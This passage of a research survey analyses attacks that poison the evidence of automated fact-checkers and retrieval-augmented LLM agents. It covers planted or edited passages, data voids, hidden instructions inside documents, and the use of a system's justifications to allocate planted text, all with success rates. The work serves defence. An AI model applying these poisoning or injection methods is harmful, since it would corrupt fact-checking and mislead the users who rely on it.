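The balance of classes had a clearer effect. When 80% of the target's training images belonged to one class, attackers could easily make the target mistake the rarer class for the common one, but the reverse was extremely hard. If text classifiers behave similarly, FEVER's surplus of Supported claims may be another reason why KGAT so readily accepts false claims and so rarely rejects true ones. In that case, an attacker whose own dataset had a different balance could also misjudge which verdicts were easy to change.

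*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested three attacks on five deepfake detectors, and its results appear to show that attackers don't need the defender's distribution. The table shows the share of altered images that the detectors misclassified. "Familiar" images came from the dataset used to train the detectors, and "new" ones came from a second dataset.

| Where the attack was tested | PGD attack | FGSM attack | FPBA attack |
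|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, same detector | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Familiar images, different detector | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| New images, same detector | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| New images, different detector | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues infer from the results on new images that an attacker can do serious damage without access to the defender's data distribution. But they trained every surrogate and every target on the same dataset, and only the images under attack came from elsewhere. Attacks on the new images did no better when they used the target detector itself than when they used a different one, so the lower success rates cannot come from a lack of knowledge about the target. The equivalent attacker against a fact-checker would have the defender's training claims and attack claims on an unfamiliar subject.

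In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised 50 strings against the Contriever retriever using a sample of ordinary questions, then added them to other collections, including FEVER's. The attacker had white-box access to Contriever but no claims from FEVER. At least one string reached the top 20 for 97.9% of FEVER claims when the sample came from Natural Questions, and for 86.4% when it came from MS MARCO. The Natural Questions strings reached the top 20 for 99.4% of unseen questions from Natural Questions itself. Both sets were less successful on a collection of scientific documents, where the rates were 76.1% and 71.4% respectively.

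Using the wrong model hurt the attack far more than using the wrong data. Strings built for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time even against a version of Contriever that had been trained somewhat further. These results concern an unusually vulnerable retriever, and they measure only retrieval. When Zhong and colleagues made each string begin with a fixed false statement, ten strings reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% for ten unrestricted strings.

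Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, explain why a small sample of queries can go a long way. In the notation used earlier for retrievers, the attacker looks for a passage *p* that maximises

(1/*n*) Σ f_Q(*c*ᵢ) · f_T(*p*)

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the sample queries. Only the average of their vectors matters, and a modest sample can estimate an average well. They focus on an attacker who knows the subject that people will ask about and who has, or generates with a program, a few example queries. In one test, a single passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of other queries on the same subject. This attacker also has the retriever's parameters.

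A surrogate verifier trained on the wrong kind of claim can answer Not Enough Information too often, as *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) reports for a model with no training on SciFact's own claims. How much this would hurt an attacker depends on how they use the surrogate. In stance filtering, the attacker only compares candidate sentences. If the surrogate gives two sentences a 30% and a 20% chance of being support when the right figures are 80% and 60%, the attacker still picks the better one. But an attacker who keeps revising until the surrogate returns Supported would waste effort on passages that already work.

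### Do language models make labelled claims unnecessary?

The work of labelling was already shrinking when Abdelnabi and Fritz named it as the main obstacle. In *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a program to write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages and turn them into claims that the passages supported, refuted or left open. Each claim came with the right verdict because the program had constructed it to fit that verdict. Training on these claims raised the F1 score of a RoBERTa verifier on FEVER from 50% to 77%, about the same as training on 2,000 hand-made examples. An attacker could use the same method to build a surrogate from public text without labelling anything by hand.

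Some attacks work without labelled claims. Du and colleagues used Grover unmodified and had no surrogate verifier. On Refuted claims, their attack still lowered KGAT's accuracy about as much as Abdelnabi and Fritz's generator, which learned from all of FEVER and used stance filtering. On claims with too little evidence, it was much stronger. The comparison favours Du and colleagues because they planted far more text and their generator often copied the claim. Even so, it is hard to argue that Abdelnabi and Fritz's attacker needed its 145,000 labelled claims.

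General-purpose language models have since replaced the labelled claims in both of their uses, as GPT-4o does in ADMIT. The attacker still needs to know what a fact-checker classifies as support, but a language model has usually learned enough about that.

Labelled claims should matter more for attacks that exploit the quirks of a particular classifier. Lookalike characters work by disrupting how a model splits text into tokens, so GPT-4o's reaction to them would be a poor guide to how a BERT-based verifier would react. An attacker expecting such a verifier would probably do better with a small BERT model trained on a few thousand claims. No published comparison settles this, because Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT only on language models and Abdelnabi and Fritz tested their attacks only on trained classifiers.

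Public benchmarks also make it hard to show that a language model can serve as a surrogate without the defender's data. FEVER has been online since 2018, and GPT-4o may well have been trained on its claims and labels. An attacker who uses GPT-4o as a surrogate for a FEVER-trained verifier could then benefit from the defender's training set without having a copy. A fair test would use claims that annotators wrote and labelled after the surrogate's training ended, and a verifier trained on claims that were never published.

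## What must the attacker know about the documents already in the corpus?

To camouflage evidence, an attacker must find the existing passages that settle the claim and be able to replace them. Planting only requires adding a passage, which the attacker can write from the claim without reading the corpus. The existing documents still matter, because the planted passage has to compete with any genuine evidence they contain.

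### Replacing evidence and adding to it

Abdelnabi and Fritz ran the same attacks on KGAT both with the attacker's sentence replacing the original and with it added alongside the original. The table shows KGAT's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Goal | Claims | No attack | Replace | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible characters | Camouflaging | Supported | 89.0 | 39.7 | 88.3 |
| Imperceptible characters | Camouflaging | Refuted | 71.2 | 50.3 | 70.6 |
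| Word replacement | Camouflaging | Supported | 89.0 | 50.7 | 88.8 |
| Word replacement | Camouflaging | Refuted | 71.2 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| Rewriting | Planting | Refuted | 71.2 | 49.2 | 51.2 |

The camouflaging attacks almost stopped working when the attacker could only add text, because the retriever still found the original sentence and the verifier still read it. Adding a vague paraphrase failed for the same reason. The rewriting attack lost only two points, because a false sentence can mislead KGAT even when the true one is still there.

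Abdelnabi and Fritz found that an attacker needs to replace evidence, but they describe this as a finding about current attacks and models. A future attacker might hide a passage by adding text that outranks it. However, simply adding random Wikipedia sentences had little effect when Du and colleagues tried it.

FEVER also makes camouflaging easier than elsewhere. Few sentences are relevant to each claim, and all are on Wikipedia, which may explain why editing only the top-ranked sentence did so much damage. On the open web, the same fact may appear in a newspaper, an official record and an encyclopedia, and the attacker would have to find and change every copy. For this reason, Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend that fact-checkers use diverse and independent sources.

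Planting needs much less. When the attacker added a single rewritten sentence and removed nothing, KGAT's accuracy on Refuted claims fell to 44%. (The 51.2% in the table is higher because that version of the attack did not choose among candidate sentences.)

Reading the genuine evidence helped the attacker only slightly. With stance filtering, rewriting that evidence lowered accuracy on Refuted claims by 3.6 points more than generating sentences from the claim alone. The two attacks use different language models, so this difference may not come from reading the corpus.

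### Competition for places in the evidence set

As in the tests of ADMIT, five planted passages can fill a top-five evidence set but at most half of a top-ten set. In general, when *m* planted passages compete for *k* places, the planted share of the evidence set is at most

min(*m*, *k*) / *k*

| Passages retrieved (*k*) | Planted, at most | Clean, at least | Largest planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
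| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Zou and colleagues tested the last case as a defence against PoisonedRAG. When the system retrieved 50 passages, one in ten of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, down from 99% with five passages. Longer evidence sets also require more computation per answer, and an attacker can respond by planting more passages.

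A clean passage doesn't necessarily contradict the planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of the top five passages were relevant. For most questions, fewer than three were. If a top-ten set contains five planted and five clean passages, and only two of the clean ones address the point in dispute, the planted passages outnumber those two five to two.

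The same paper introduced CorruptRAG, the source-discrediting attack that Korn later ran on GPT-5-mini. The attacker cannot see the corpus but knows the correct answer, for instance from asking the system beforehand. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini reading five passages, CorruptRAG succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 69% for a single PoisonedRAG text. When the researchers added more correct information as a defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only to 80%.

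An attacker who knows roughly what the clean evidence contains can therefore succeed even when clean passages outnumber the planted ones. These results come from question answering, however, and a trained classifier such as KGAT might not be affected by a passage that disparages other sources. The knowledge is easy to get, since someone promoting a false claim often knows the truth, and ADMIT's attacker gets similar knowledge from a web search.

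### Accuracy as the poisoned share rises

The *GPE* benchmark uses no retriever and sets the evidence directly. Each of its 638 claims comes with three documents, and the benchmark replaces none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The verifiers are two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, each combined with four methods of weighing evidence. In the simplest, the model makes a single judgment. In another, RAFTS, it first builds arguments for and against the claim.

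There are four kinds of poisoned document. Two are newly written false text, one in the style of PoisonedRAG and one designed to be fluent and persuasive. The third is a real document about the claim with decisive details changed, such as a name, date or quantity. The fourth contains instructions for the verifier to ignore the other evidence. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight combinations of model and method.

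| Poisoned documents | None | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive false text | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG-style text | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Edited real documents | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Hidden instructions | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

The edited documents did the most damage, and only they require the attacker to have a genuine document on the subject. With one poisoned document in three, they lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points more than newly written false text did. This difference is a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains by reading the corpus, because the attacks differ in other ways too. It shrank to 2 or 3 points when all three documents were poisoned.

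Having a majority of genuine documents gave little protection. The first edited document caused a 23-point drop, even though two genuine ones remained. The second caused a further drop of about 8 points, and the third about 11.

Part of this drop comes from strict scoring, because accuracy counts only exact matches and *GPE* has six possible verdicts, including "mostly true" and "half true". For GPT-5.4 with RAFTS, one edited document cut accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%, but a second score, which gives partial credit for verdicts close to the right one, fell only from 82.5 to 61.4. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have been within two steps of the correct one on the five-step scale from false to true. The benchmark doesn't report how often the verifier returned exactly the verdict the attacker wanted.

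### Claims on which little has been published

For some claims, there is hardly any clean evidence to compete with the attacker's text. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for a search that has few relevant results, none, or only very poor ones. The nearest equivalent in FEVER is a claim whose correct verdict is Not Enough Information. Abdelnabi and Fritz's generated sentences cut KGAT's accuracy by 40 points on these claims and by 29 points on Refuted claims, where contradicting evidence was available.

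FEVER may make such evidence seem more common than it is. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 misleading claims. After setting aside 25 claims that a text-based system could not handle, such as those about manipulated images, the researchers found that fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had traced the claim to its source and shown that the source was unreliable or that the claim misused it.

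One example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers investigated, nobody had written that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A system that only compares the claim with retrieved passages would have found nothing to refute it.

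Once a fact-check of a false claim appears, evidence refuting the claim is easy to find. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with Google results. For about 70% of its 16,244 false claims, an automatic search found "leaked" evidence, meaning evidence that existed only because someone had already checked the claim.

They then read the evidence for 100 claims where the automatic search had found no leak. Only 15 had refuting evidence that did not come from an earlier fact-check. Forty had supporting evidence, and for 35 of these, that evidence was misinformation. An attack experiment would count such passages as clean because the attacker did not write them, even though they support the attacker's verdict. An attacker who acts before anyone publishes a refutation may therefore need to know little beyond the fact that no refutation exists.

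Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested data voids on the live web. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that small aircraft at an airshow are always red, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them, and then published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

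The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Of the answers that used or cited its content, 73% gave no warning about it. A skeptical tone made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the page out of the answers.

A lack of competition did not guarantee that a page would appear in an answer. The 15 pages that search engines had to discover unaided never did, while pages on a long-established site appeared in 38% to 78% of answers, depending on the system. The odds of success also varied by topic, and were highest for falsehoods attached to a recent event and lowest for conspiracy theories.

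Guerra and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the page was cited, used or merely listed, so the 31% is not a rate of wrong verdicts. They also didn't run a comparison with well-covered subjects, so the study can't show how much the void helped. One topic involved a heavily covered news story and had a success rate of only 11%, but a single topic is weak evidence.

It is also unclear how often ordinary users run into data voids. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found relatively few in its sample of searches, though it treats this as a probable lower bound. But an attacker can create a data void by inventing a name or term, knowing that the corpus contains nothing about it.

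### Pages that agents keep returning to

On well-covered subjects, an attacker can learn about the corpus by watching what searches return. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang and colleagues, measured how predictable those results are. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open-source research agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For each page *u*, they calculated its recurrence:

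ρ(*u*) = questions for which the agent retrieved *u* / all questions on the topic

A page with high recurrence gives an attacker many chances to influence an answer, although the agent may still ignore what it says.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, mainly Reddit. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had such a page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product comparison questions. The pages that the agents retrieved overlapped only partly, even though all three agents used Google results. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of 181 recurring pages, so an attacker who observes one agent learns only some of what another will retrieve.

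For the main attack, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often on a topic. They edited the short excerpt that the search engine returned for that page, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product, business or other entity. Their software made the change after the search engine returned the excerpt and before the agent received it, so they altered nothing on the web.

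| Result, as a share of reports | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received the altered excerpt | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the invented entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, counting only runs where the agent received the excerpt | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The figures in the last row, 38% to 51%, are the rates at which reports named the entity once the altered text had reached the agent, although the paper's abstract describes them as citation rates. Across all reports, 34% to 61% cited the page and 22% to 37% named the entity.

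Zhang and colleagues also tested longer additions to whole Reddit threads, choosing three target pages per topic. The added text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of the reports named the entity.

In the threat model, the attacker does not need to know the user's question or the agent's searches or models, but the experiment gave the attacker some of this information. Zhang and colleagues chose pages from the agents' searches and showed 80% of each topic's questions to the language model that wrote the planted text. An attacker who had only searched the topic independently might have chosen a less useful page or written a less relevant addition.

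The attack also depended on the topic. For questions about weight-loss supplements, none of the agents received the altered text, because they rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice. In a separate test of Co-STORM on a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the altered text reached the agent 21.5% of the time, and 10% of reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

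Commercial agents differ in how much they rely on user-written pages. On the same 176 questions, these pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues could not attack either system without publishing false text on the live web. They could also see only the pages that the systems cited, which may be fewer than the systems read.

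These agents were making recommendations, not checking claims, and no source on the web contradicts praise for a restaurant that does not exist. A false claim about a real event would often appear alongside genuine reports in the same search results, so the attacks may succeed less often against a fact-checker.

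## Must the attacker know the claim's wording, the system's searches or its past answers?

Planted evidence must be in the corpus before the fact-checker searches, so an attacker usually prepares it without seeing the user's exact wording or the searches the system will run. If the fact-checker is public, though, the attacker can submit the claim first and study the answer.

### The claim's wording

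Most attacks on evidence start from the exact claim or question, and the black-box version of PoisonedRAG copies it into the planted text. An attacker who invents a false claim knows its original wording, but others may reword the claim before anyone checks it.

To test how much the claim's exact wording matters, Abdelnabi and Fritz prepared attacks on KGAT using the original FEVER claims, then had KGAT check paraphrases against the same altered evidence. The language model PEGASUS wrote several paraphrases of each claim. From those that kept every name in the claim, they chose the one with the highest retrieval score against the original. They dropped claims for which PEGASUS produced only exact copies or always lost a name. They also dropped claims whose paraphrase changed KGAT's verdict even without an attack, so that any later change would come from the attack. About 70% of the data remained.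 The table shows KGAT's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Claims | No attack | Original claim | Paraphrased claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible characters | Supported | 92.2 | 41.1 | 44.8 |
| Imperceptible characters | Refuted | 71.2 | 51.6 | 46.6 |
| Paraphrased evidence | Supported | 92.2 | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| Paraphrased evidence | Refuted | 71.2 | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| Rewriting | Refuted | 71.2 | 40.5 | 39.1 |
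| Generation | Refuted | 71.2 | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| Generation | Not Enough Information | 75.4 | 33.8 | 32.9 |

The planting attacks (rewriting and generation) worked slightly better on the reworded claims than on the originals. Rewording the claims hurt the attacker most when the attack paraphrased the evidence for Supported claims, where accuracy was 6.7 points higher than with the original wording. The attacker chose those paraphrases because they ranked low against the original wording, and they may match a reworded claim better.

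The test was mild because the filters kept only paraphrases that closely resembled the original. It would not have included a user's description of the film *Soul Food* that left out the title.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on fact-checking agents. They planted one passage for every 100 clean ones, then gave the fact-checker a paraphrase of the claim. The success rate of their own attack, Fact2Fiction, fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. PoisonedRAG's success rate hardly changed on either system, so Fact2Fiction's lead over it on InFact shrank from 10.2 percentage points to 4.0. The exact wording may matter more to an attack like Fact2Fiction, which predicts a system's sub-questions, than to one like PoisonedRAG, which only restates the claim.

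### Targeting a fact instead of a sentence

In both of these tests, the attacker started with one version of the claim. MIRAGE's attacker knows only which fact to falsify. Chen and colleagues define the goal as finding the document *d* that maximises

E[ R(*q*, *d*) × G(*q*, *d*) ], averaged over questions *q* drawn from Q(*f*)

Here Q(*f*) is the distribution of questions that people might ask about the fact *f*. R is 1 if the system retrieves *d* for the question and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 if the answer repeats the false version of the fact. The product is 1 only when both happen.

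The attacker can't observe Q(*f*), so a language model writes substitute questions from the point of view of six kinds of user, such as a novice and an expert.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe), with 1,000 trials on each. They planted one false document per trial, and the system passed five documents to GPT-4o mini. They calculated success rates only over trials where the system retrieved the false document, so the overall success rates in the table are their rates multiplied by the retrieval rates.

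| Dataset | False document retrieved | False answer, if retrieved | False answer, overall | PoisonedRAG, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| FinQA | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| TiEBe | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |

PoisonedRAG also had to use the generated questions here, and it still succeeded between 39% and 83% of the time. A guessed question can therefore give an attacker much of the benefit of the real one, though this comparison doesn't show how much the real wording would have added, because none of the attackers had it.

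The guesses worked because they were close to the real questions. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the average similarity between a real BioASQ question and the questions generated for the same fact was 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the closest set generated for a different item. Paraphrasing the real questions lowered the overall success rate on BioASQ only from 59.3% to 55.8%.

The attacker still has to know which fact people will ask about. When one document was used to falsify many facts from its source, overall success fell to 16–19% on the three datasets. On BioASQ and FinQA, the system retrieved the document for only about 40% of questions. On TiEBe it did so for 90%, but the document usually failed to change the answer.

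Retrieving 20 documents instead of five did not help against MIRAGE on BioASQ. The system retrieved the false document more often, in 95.1% of trials, but the document changed the answer less often once retrieved, so the attack's overall success rate stayed almost the same, at 59.7%. A longer list includes more genuine evidence, but it also leaves room for a planted document that doesn't match the question very well.

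MIRAGE attacks question answering, and a fact-checker may be easier or harder to predict. An attacker who supports a claim has less to guess, because the claim already contains the answer its author wants people to believe. An attacker who wants to refute a true claim has to anticipate which details people will include in it.

### The system's searches

Knowing the claim may not be enough when an agent splits it into sub-questions. The agent's narrower searches may not retrieve passages written for the whole claim, and any passages they do retrieve may not answer the sub-question.

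He and colleagues measured both effects with PoisonedRAG. They attacked DEFAME, InFact and a simple system that searches once for the whole claim, planting 8 passages for every 100 clean ones.

| System | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 88.1% | 57.4% |
| DEFAME | 83.9% | 42.4% |
| InFact | 63.2% | 45.3% |

On DEFAME, the planted share was only about four points lower than on the simple system, but the attack's success rate was 15 points lower. Most of DEFAME's advantage must therefore come from how it uses the passages after retrieving them. InFact also retrieved a smaller share of planted text. The systems differ in more than how they split claims, so the drop can't be attributed to splitting alone.

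In Fact2Fiction, the attacker guesses the system's searches. For each claim, a language model writes up to ten sub-questions and up to five possible searches for each one. The attacker then writes false evidence for the sub-questions and adds the guessed searches to it. When He and colleagues replaced the guessed searches with the claim itself, the attack's success rate at 8% planting fell from 63.6% to 49.4% on DEFAME and from 59.9% to 47.8% on InFact. It fell by only 4.2 points on the simple system, which searches for the claim itself.

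At 1% planting, guessing the system's searches made a difference of only about three points on either agent. Guessing seems to help most when an attacker has enough passages to cover many different searches.

The attacker and the fact-checkers in these tests all used GPT-4o-mini, which could have made the guesses unusually accurate. He and colleagues also tried other language models on each side and report that the attack still worked. DEFAME is also a useful check because it plans its searches as it goes rather than first writing a list of sub-questions.

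Letting a system write its own searches doesn't always protect it. Wu and colleagues ran ADMIT against an agent built on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and searching. They planted five passages per claim, and each search returned five results. The agent retrieved at least 98% of the planted passages, and ADMIT succeeded on 88% to 94% of claims. On three of the four datasets, ADMIT succeeded more often against the agent than against GPT-4o with a single search.

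The difference from He and colleagues' results may come from the claims. FEVER and SciFact claims are often short statements of one fact, so an agent's searches probably stay close to the original wording. The AVeriTeC claims that He and colleagues used often raise several questions. Another possible reason is that ADMIT's planted passages could fill all five results of a search.

An attacker may not need to predict an agent's follow-up questions, because planted documents can help to produce them. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search, plan further questions from what they find, and then write a long report. If planted documents appear in the first search, the agent may ask follow-up questions that match other planted documents.

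Pan and colleagues tested this on 25 research questions with an open-source agent, GPT Researcher. They extracted 30 claims from each report and had a language model judge which ones matched the planted documents. Their score gives more weight to claims about causes or the overall interpretation of a subject than to isolated facts. With five planted documents mixed with web results, the matching claims made up 26.4% of the report under this weighting.

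Under the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the user's question, but Pan and colleagues chose a false narrative for each test question and wrote documents to fit it. They also entered those documents as candidates in every search, where they had to outrank real pages. A real attacker would first have to get the documents into those search results. More rounds of research did not steadily increase the damage. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth.

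Reminding the agent of the original question whenever it planned a follow-up cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten of the questions. A fact-checker could be reminded of the claim in the same way, since the claim stays fixed throughout the investigation. Pan and colleagues did not test fact-checkers, but a system like DEFAME is probably more exposed to this kind of steering than one that writes all its questions at the start.

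### What an answer can reveal

An attacker who can submit claims may have to guess less. The table lists the kinds of output a fact-checker might show, roughly from least to most informative.

| Output | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what surrogates suggest |
| Verdict | Whether the system currently gives the wanted verdict |
| Verdict with a score | How close the system is to another verdict |
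| Cited sources | Where the evidence came from and what planted text must compete with |
| Justification | Which evidence and reasoning decided the verdict |

The order is only approximate, because a score and a list of sources reveal different things. In the Soul Food example, an attacker who saw only the verdict would have concluded that the planted sentences did nothing, while one who saw a score would have seen a small effect.

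The timing of the answers an attacker sees also matters. Answers from before the attack show what to write, and answers from after it show whether the planted text worked. To use the later answers, the attacker has to wait until the system has added the text to its corpus, then plant a revised version and wait again. ADMIT and MIRAGE avoid this wait by testing text on surrogates, so they work against a system that reveals nothing.

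### How Fact2Fiction uses justifications

Fact2Fiction uses one answer per claim, which the attacker obtains before planting any evidence. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening. The fact-checker refutes it and explains that the bill places minor limits on community gardening but lets people grow food for themselves. An attacker who had read this explanation would target the point about personal gardening, while one who hadn't might write that the bill restricts gardening in general, which would not rebut the explanation.

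The justification also shows which sub-questions matter. For the food bill, whether the text bans gardening matters more than how the public reacted. The attacker gives each sub-question a weight based on its relevance to the justification, then divides the planted passages roughly in proportion:

*m*ₖ ≈ *m* × *w*ₖ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₗ)

Here *m* is the total number of planted passages, *w*ₖ is the weight of sub-question *k*, and *l* is the number of sub-questions. With eight passages and four sub-questions weighted 4, 2, 1 and 1, the attacker would plant four, two, one and one. Without the justification, the attacker would plant two for each sub-question.

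He and colleagues tested claims from AVeriTeC's development set, 269 that DEFAME had judged correctly and 274 that InFact had. Each claim had about 823 clean items, so planting at 1% meant adding about eight passages and planting at 8% meant adding about 66. Each planted passage had at most 30 words. They then removed the two uses of the justification, first one, then the other. The table shows attack success rates.

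| Version of the attack | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| False evidence written without the justification | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Passages divided evenly | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |

Reading the justification to decide what to write added 1.5 to 6.6 points. The smallest gain, on DEFAME at 1%, was about four of the 269 claims. Knowing how to divide the passages added much more when there were few of them: 7.8 points on DEFAME and 12.4 on InFact. At 8%, it added 4.0 points on DEFAME and 3.0 on InFact, because the attacker had enough passages to cover every sub-question anyway.

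At 1%, dividing the passages evenly removed nearly all of Fact2Fiction's advantage over PoisonedRAG on DEFAME, and on InFact it made the attack slightly worse than PoisonedRAG. Splitting a small number of passages among many sub-questions apparently helps only if the attacker knows which sub-questions decide the verdict.

In these tests, an attacker who didn't know how to divide the planted passages could make up for it by planting twice as many. With passages planted at 2% (about 16) and divided evenly, the attack succeeded 43.8% of the time on DEFAME and 52.6% on InFact. Both rates are higher than those of the full attack at 1% (about eight passages).

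No version of the attack removed both uses of the justification at once, so the justification's total value to the attacker is unknown. Adding the two separate losses could overstate or understate it, depending on whether the attack needs both uses or can work with either one. The comparison with PoisonedRAG doesn't isolate this value either, because Fact2Fiction also guesses sub-questions and searches. He et al. didn't test an attacker who reads a justification from a surrogate fact-checker. The code for DEFAME and InFact is public, so an attacker could run one of them and use its explanation to attack another system.

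### Cited sources

The sources a system cites can help an attacker decide where to publish. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, argue that systems expose themselves to attack when they cite sources to earn users' trust. Their attacker finds cited sites that let anyone upload content, collects documents from them, and publishes altered versions there. The attacker doesn't know the retriever or any user's question, and aims to make the system less accurate in general.

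In offline tests with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, this broad attack usually had a fairly small effect. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with the Contriever retriever but by only about 2% to 4% with three others. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25 and by 2% to 5% with the other retrievers.

Choi and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Perplexity on the live web. They invented people, published profiles of them, and confirmed that both systems answered questions about them correctly. They then published contradictory documents. They did the same for rare species, where genuine pages already existed.

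| Subject | System | Planted documents used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

In these tests, the researchers instructed the systems to compare sources and prefer reliable ones. This helped little with questions about invented people, because the researchers had written all the evidence on both sides. The attack had a much smaller effect on questions about rare species, and that result is a better guide to subjects with genuine coverage, although the test used only a few questions per subject.

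These experiments show that an attacker can use cited sites to reach the system, but they don't measure how much the citations helped. They didn't include an attacker who had to guess which sites to use, and Wikipedia and LinkedIn would have been easy guesses. Citations may be more useful for revealing the competing evidence. Joint-GCG, for example, lost most of its benefit when the attacker could not see the genuine passages.

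### Learning from repeated answers

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker far more feedback than a justification. Its attack, CREO, keeps up to ten strategies for writing false documents. A language model compares the search agent's reasoning in successful and failed attacks, revises the strategies, and keeps those that work best. The defender also adapts, because the agent receives a description of the attacker's strategies.

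The attacker knows the question, sees the agent's complete reasoning, and can insert a document directly into its search results. Wang and colleagues tested five language models on three datasets of multi-step questions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent accepted the false document as evidence, or if it noticed a contradiction and refused to answer. The table averages their results over the 15 combinations of model and dataset. AuthChain is an earlier attack that does not learn from the agent's responses.

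| Attack and defence | Accepted false evidence | Refused to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, no defence | 51.1% | 4.7% | 55.7% |
| AuthChain, updated defence | 23.9% | 13.6% | 37.5% |
| CREO, first round, no defence | 26.7% | 47.9% | 74.6% |
| CREO, third round, updated defence | 17.3% | 47.7% | 64.9% |

CREO's higher total comes from making agents give up. AuthChain got agents to accept false evidence more often than CREO did, both with and without the updated defence. In a fact-checker, giving up would resemble a verdict of Not Enough Information or conflicting evidence. CREO might therefore suit an attacker who wants to stop a false claim from being refuted, but it would do worse on a measure that counts only the attacker's chosen verdict.

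Feedback from the agent's reasoning had a modest effect. In the first round, Wang and colleagues compared the full method with a fixed set of strategies on four combinations of model and dataset, with 100 questions each. The full method lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 10 points. This probably understates the feedback's total value, because the fixed set also came from comparing the agent's earlier reasoning.

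### Should a fact-checker publish its justifications?

He and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. In their tests, revealing the system's justification reduced security, but the effect was large only when the attacker could plant few passages. Withholding the justification would not stop an attacker who could plant twice as many. It would also do little to protect claims that professional fact-checkers have already investigated, since their published articles explain what decided the verdict.

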